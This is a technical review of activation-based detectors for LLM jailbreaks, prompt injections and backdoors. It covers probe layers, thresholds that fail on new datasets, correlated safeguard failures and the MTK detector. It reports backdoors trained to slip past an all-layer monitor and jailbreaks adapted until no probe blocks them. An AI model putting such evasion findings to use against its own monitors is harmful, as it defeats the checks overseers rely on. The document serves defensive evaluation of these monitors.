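If suffix jailbreaks stand out in early layers because of their unusual tokens, a pasted error log or a question in a rare language might stand out there too. To tell whether an early alarm marks an attack, researchers would have to put harmless requests in the same wording as the jailbreaks. Min and colleagues describe no test on harmless role-play, odd formatting or other languages. In Llama-3, their results leave two cells empty:

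| Share of prompts flagged | No added wording | Softer role-play | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 27% | 62% | 92% |
| Harmless request | 13% | not tested | not tested |

If the added wording multiplies the odds of an alarm by the same factor for harmless requests as for harmful ones, the detector would flag about 40 percent of harmless role-plays and 82 percent of harmless requests in a DAN template. These are rough guesses, but testing the detector on such requests would be easy. The standard injection probes failed Kale and Vishwanath's version of this test.

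Probe results also suggest that early layers reflect where a prompt came from, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's layer-8 probe separates two harmless collections better than it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. But late layers contain plenty of this information too. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a classifier reading the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B identified which of 18 datasets a prompt belonged to with 89 percent accuracy, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. A detector reading a late layer could therefore also raise an alarm because the text is unfamiliar.

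### Thresholds and scores on new collections

Thresholds set on one collection of harmless prompts can fail badly on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each of their Vicuna-7B probes to block 1 percent of a collection of 805 general instructions, then applied the same thresholds to other harmless prompts:

| Share of harmless prompts blocked | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions used for the threshold | 1.3% | 1.8% |
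| Benign counterparts of harmful requests | 7% | 26% |
| Prompts designed to provoke needless refusals | 1% | 15% |

The middle-layer probe detects harm better, but its threshold transfers worse. This may be because the benign counterparts resemble harmful requests in subject, so a probe that responds to dangerous subjects will give them higher scores. With only 100 counterparts, the 26 percent figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way, but it is still well above 1 percent.

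Fomin tested transfer on a larger scale, using linear probes and about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognized the source of such a prompt would also know its label. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the missing one:

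| AUROC | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Pooling the scores of many separately trained probes, whose scales can differ, may explain part of the drop, but the failures on individual datasets are too large for it to explain all of it. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 99 percent of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

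The Llama probe's false positive rate also varied greatly between harmless datasets that it hadn't seen in training, although the threshold on its output was always 0.5:

| Harmless dataset left out of training | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% |
| SoftAge (prompt-writing examples) | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6% |
| Enron (company emails) | 17.4% |

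An operator who tested only on Dolly would expect 40 false alarms in 10,000 harmless prompts but would get about 1,740 if the prompts were emails like Enron's.

Fomin also tested a detector that compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the average attack and the average harmless prompt. This method is more like the all-layer score, but it needs labelled attacks and uses only one layer. It raised fewer false alarms on the Enron emails (7.3 percent), but caught only 34 percent of the injections in LLMail, another email dataset, while the probe caught 71 percent.

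Removing information about datasets doesn't solve the problem. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Evidently, some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried came close to eliminating the gap.

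The choice of layer mattered too, but mostly because of one dataset. BIPIA, which also supplied the injections for Min and colleagues' tests, accounts for a seventh of Fomin's prompts. Nearly all of its prompts are attacks. The last row here is calculated from the published averages:

| Accuracy when left out, Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 19 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
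| BIPIA (injections) | 7% | 8% | 14% | 60% | 63% |
| LLMail (injections) | 58% | 56% | 72% | 84% | 71% |
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | 94% | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| All datasets | 72% | 72% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| All except BIPIA | 82% | 83% | 84% | 86% | 85% |

The last layers look about 10 points better than layer 19 when BIPIA is included, but without BIPIA the best and worst layers differ by about 4 points. No layer is best for every dataset. Fomin tested no layers below 19, so the comparison doesn't cover early layers.

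### Backdoors trained to avoid the detector

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector it has to get past. Min and colleagues tested this for three backdoors in Llama-3 with the insult payload. They trained the backdoors to keep the all-layer score low, at three strengths, and measured the residual attack success rate with both the all-layer detector and the single-layer version at layer 29:

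| Strength of avoidance | "BadMagic": all layers | One layer | "Current year: 2024": all layers | One layer | "Discussing OpenAI": all layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 97% | 2% | 98.5% | 0% | 35% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 90% | 4% | 97% | 76.5% | 100% |

In this study, merging layers helped most clearly against adaptive backdoors. Without adaptation, the single-layer and all-layer scores performed about equally on this model. After adaptation, the single-layer score was nearly useless, while the all-layer score still stopped most attacks from two of the three backdoors. The paper describes training the backdoors only against the all-layer score, so the single-layer score apparently failed against backdoors that didn't target it specifically.

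The third backdoor is a serious exception. Its residual rate jumps from 0 to 76.5 percent between the two strongest settings, so the result at a moderate setting could not be used to predict what a more determined attacker could do. Min and colleagues suggest that attackers face a natural limit, because a backdoor under more pressure would stop working reliably. The first two backdoors do level off, but the single-layer results show that all three still worked on at least 90 percent of triggered prompts at the strongest setting, so there is no evidence here that they were starting to break.

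The researchers trained each of these backdoors only once, on one model and with one payload. They tested no adaptive jailbreaks or injections, and we can't infer from the backdoor results how well those would evade detection. Someone who plants a backdoor can change the model's weights, while a jailbreaker can change only the prompt. The jailbreaker therefore has less control over the activations, but may still have enough to evade detection.

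### Adaptive jailbreaks against an early and a middle probe

Changing the prompt was enough to defeat both of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes. On Vicuna-7B, neither probe blocked any of the 300 jailbreaks adapted to it (three runs on 100 harmful requests). The middle-layer probe had blocked 89 percent of the same requests in plain form, and the early-layer probe 21 percent. The highest score among the prompts adapted to the middle-layer probe was −10.5, well below its threshold of −5.2.

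The middle-layer probe had a much higher block rate on Llama-2, where it blocked 48 of 100 adapted prompts. Those 48 prompts were for the requests where the search had found no prompt that got past the probe, and the attack on the undefended model had succeeded on only one of those requests. A high block rate can therefore mean that the detector is stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

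A separate filter in the same study blocks prompts containing text to which the model assigns very low probability. It stopped every prompt with a gibberish suffix but none of 100 fluent jailbreaks. If the early-layer deviations that Min and colleagues found come mainly from strange tokens, fluent jailbreaks might produce weaker ones. The weaker results for softer role-play in Llama-3 are consistent with this, but only an adaptive test could settle it.

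The most effective safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 74 to 3 percent. A second kind of attack used a language model to rewrite the prompts and tried far fewer of them, yet 19 percent of attempts succeeded despite the guard, compared with 22 percent against the undefended model. The probes also made almost no difference to this attack, which succeeded in 21 percent of attempts against each.

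### Whether detectors fail together

Adding a second detector helps most when it catches what the first one misses. If two detectors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, the share that both miss is

$$p_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between their misses. With $\phi = 0$, two detectors that each miss half of the attacks together miss a quarter. With $\phi = 1$, they miss the same half, and the second adds nothing.

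Detectors on one network are likely to fail together because they read activations from the same run of the model, and each layer's hidden state contains what earlier layers added. A prompt that makes the model represent a request as harmless may therefore mislead probes at several depths. Probes trained on the same examples can also learn the same shortcut.

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for shared weaknesses in all 21 pairs of seven safeguards by attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which of the 100 requests got through. The early and middle probes had the highest correlation, 0.646. In the control, pairs of independent runs of the attack against Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. The correlations of the three control pairs differed by up to 0.094, so the 0.026 difference between the probes' correlation and the control average is little evidence of a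 shared weakness.

Much of the agreement comes from some requests being easier to get answered than others. Suppose that half of the requests succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, whatever the safeguard. Two safeguards would each fail on 50 of 100 requests, and both would fail on

$$50 \times 0.9^2 + 50 \times 0.1^2 = 41$$

That gives a correlation of 0.64 between the two safeguards' failures, even though neither failure affects the other. In the real data, controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model removed 71 percent of the average correlation among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model.

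The study doesn't show that any pair of safeguards fails together more often than would be expected from repeated attacks on an undefended model, or that the safeguards are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the shared network to cause joint failures, but their results neither confirm nor rule this out. To test it, they would need to keep the safeguards the same and vary the network.

Using both probes gave no benefit. Attacks on Vicuna succeeded 75 percent of the time against the pair, 73 percent against the middle-layer probe alone and 74 percent with no safeguard. Adding safeguards can also cause more false alarms. With all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83 percent of the benign counterparts, compared with 8 percent for the model alone.

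### Two thresholds compared with a joint score

An all-layer score may still catch an attack that evades two separate probes, because it restricts combinations of scores as well as each score alone. Suppose two layers give independent, standardized scores, and both methods are set to 10 percent false positives. Separate thresholds flag a prompt if either score is more than about 1.95 from zero, while the joint score flags it if the pair's combined distance from zero is more than about 2.15. A prompt with scores of 1.8 and 1.8 passes both separate thresholds, but the joint score catches it because its combined distance is 2.55. The joint score is therefore better against an attacker who stays just below every threshold, but it misses a prompt with scores of 2.0 and 0, which the separate thresholds catch.

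A linear probe also responds to only one direction in the hidden state, while the layer scores in Min and colleagues' all-layer detector cover every dimension of the inter-layer difference. The probes' thresholds allowed about 1 percent false positives on the calibration prompts, while the all-layer detector's allowed 10 percent or more. Both differences should make the all-layer detector harder to evade, but it is unknown how much they would help against an adaptive jailbreak.

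### Following a prompt's neighbours through the layers

The closest available test of an all-layer detector against adaptive jailbreaks is in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues against monitoring only one layer because the most informative layer varies between models and even between prompts, and because an attacker can move the signal to other layers.

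The MTK detector uses a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful prompts without jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks the bank by distance from the new prompt's last-token hidden state and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. For example, if the two closest prompts are harmful and the third is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 3. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts then checks whether the sequence of average ranks across the layers is unusual.

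In the researchers' example, jailbreaks look most like harmful requests at about layers 16 to 20 and become more like harmless prompts after about layer 22. Min and colleagues found early deviations, which is compatible with this result because MTK measures which group a prompt resembles, not how unusual its activations are.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK and four earlier detectors, each against jailbreaks adapted to it, with thresholds set for 5 percent false positives:

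| Adapted jailbreaks caught | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% |

The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading all layers instead of one. HiddenDetect reads several layers and still failed, and GradSafe uses gradients. MTK's resistance may also come partly from its use of ranks instead of a direct score, which forced the attackers to approximate what it measures. Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks could defeat it. They found that MTK worked better with all layers than with either half, but they tested this only on jailbreaks that weren't adapted to the detector.

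The researchers also estimate that 17 percent of adapted jailbreaks on Llama-2 and 13 percent on Vicuna both work and escape MTK. They multiply the attack's success rate by the share of prompts that MTK misses, which assumes that the two rates are independent. On Llama-2, 72 percent of the jailbreaks worked and MTK missed 24 percent, so the true share that did both could be anywhere from 0 to 24 percent.

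In a wider test on Llama-2, covering 27 combinations of attack version and strength, this estimate never exceeded 19 percent. MTK's detection rate fell as low as 29 percent, but at that setting only 21 percent of the jailbreaks worked. For one version of the attack, the detection rates at nine strengths take only four values (71, 76, 81 and 95 percent). This would be expected if each test used only about 20 prompts, since one prompt would then change the rate by about 5 points.

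MTK flagged only 2 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods, while catching 95 percent of ordinary suffix jailbreaks. However, its reference bank included 200 prompts from the same benchmark, so the harmless prompts weren't unfamiliar. Adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data usually reduced false alarms but often made them miss more jailbreaks. MTK's performance also depends on the choice of reference prompts. With one set of harmful references, its average AUROC was 0.929 when the harmless references came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations.

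Zhang and colleagues say role-play and sarcasm are still likely to cause false alarms. Other languages could cause them too. One of their ten attacks translates harmful requests into Zulu, and MTK detects it with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on all four models tested. If the harmless test prompts are nearly all in English, a detector could score this well just by recognizing Zulu. Testing MTK on harmless questions in Zulu would show whether it does this.

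MTK also becomes much less effective at very low false positive rates. These are its results on suffix jailbreaks that weren't adapted to it, applied to the service with 10,000 prompts and 10 attacks a day:

| False positive rate | Share of jailbreaks caught | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | about 2 | 10 |
| 1% | 74% | about 7 | 100 |
| 5% | 93% | about 9 | 500 |
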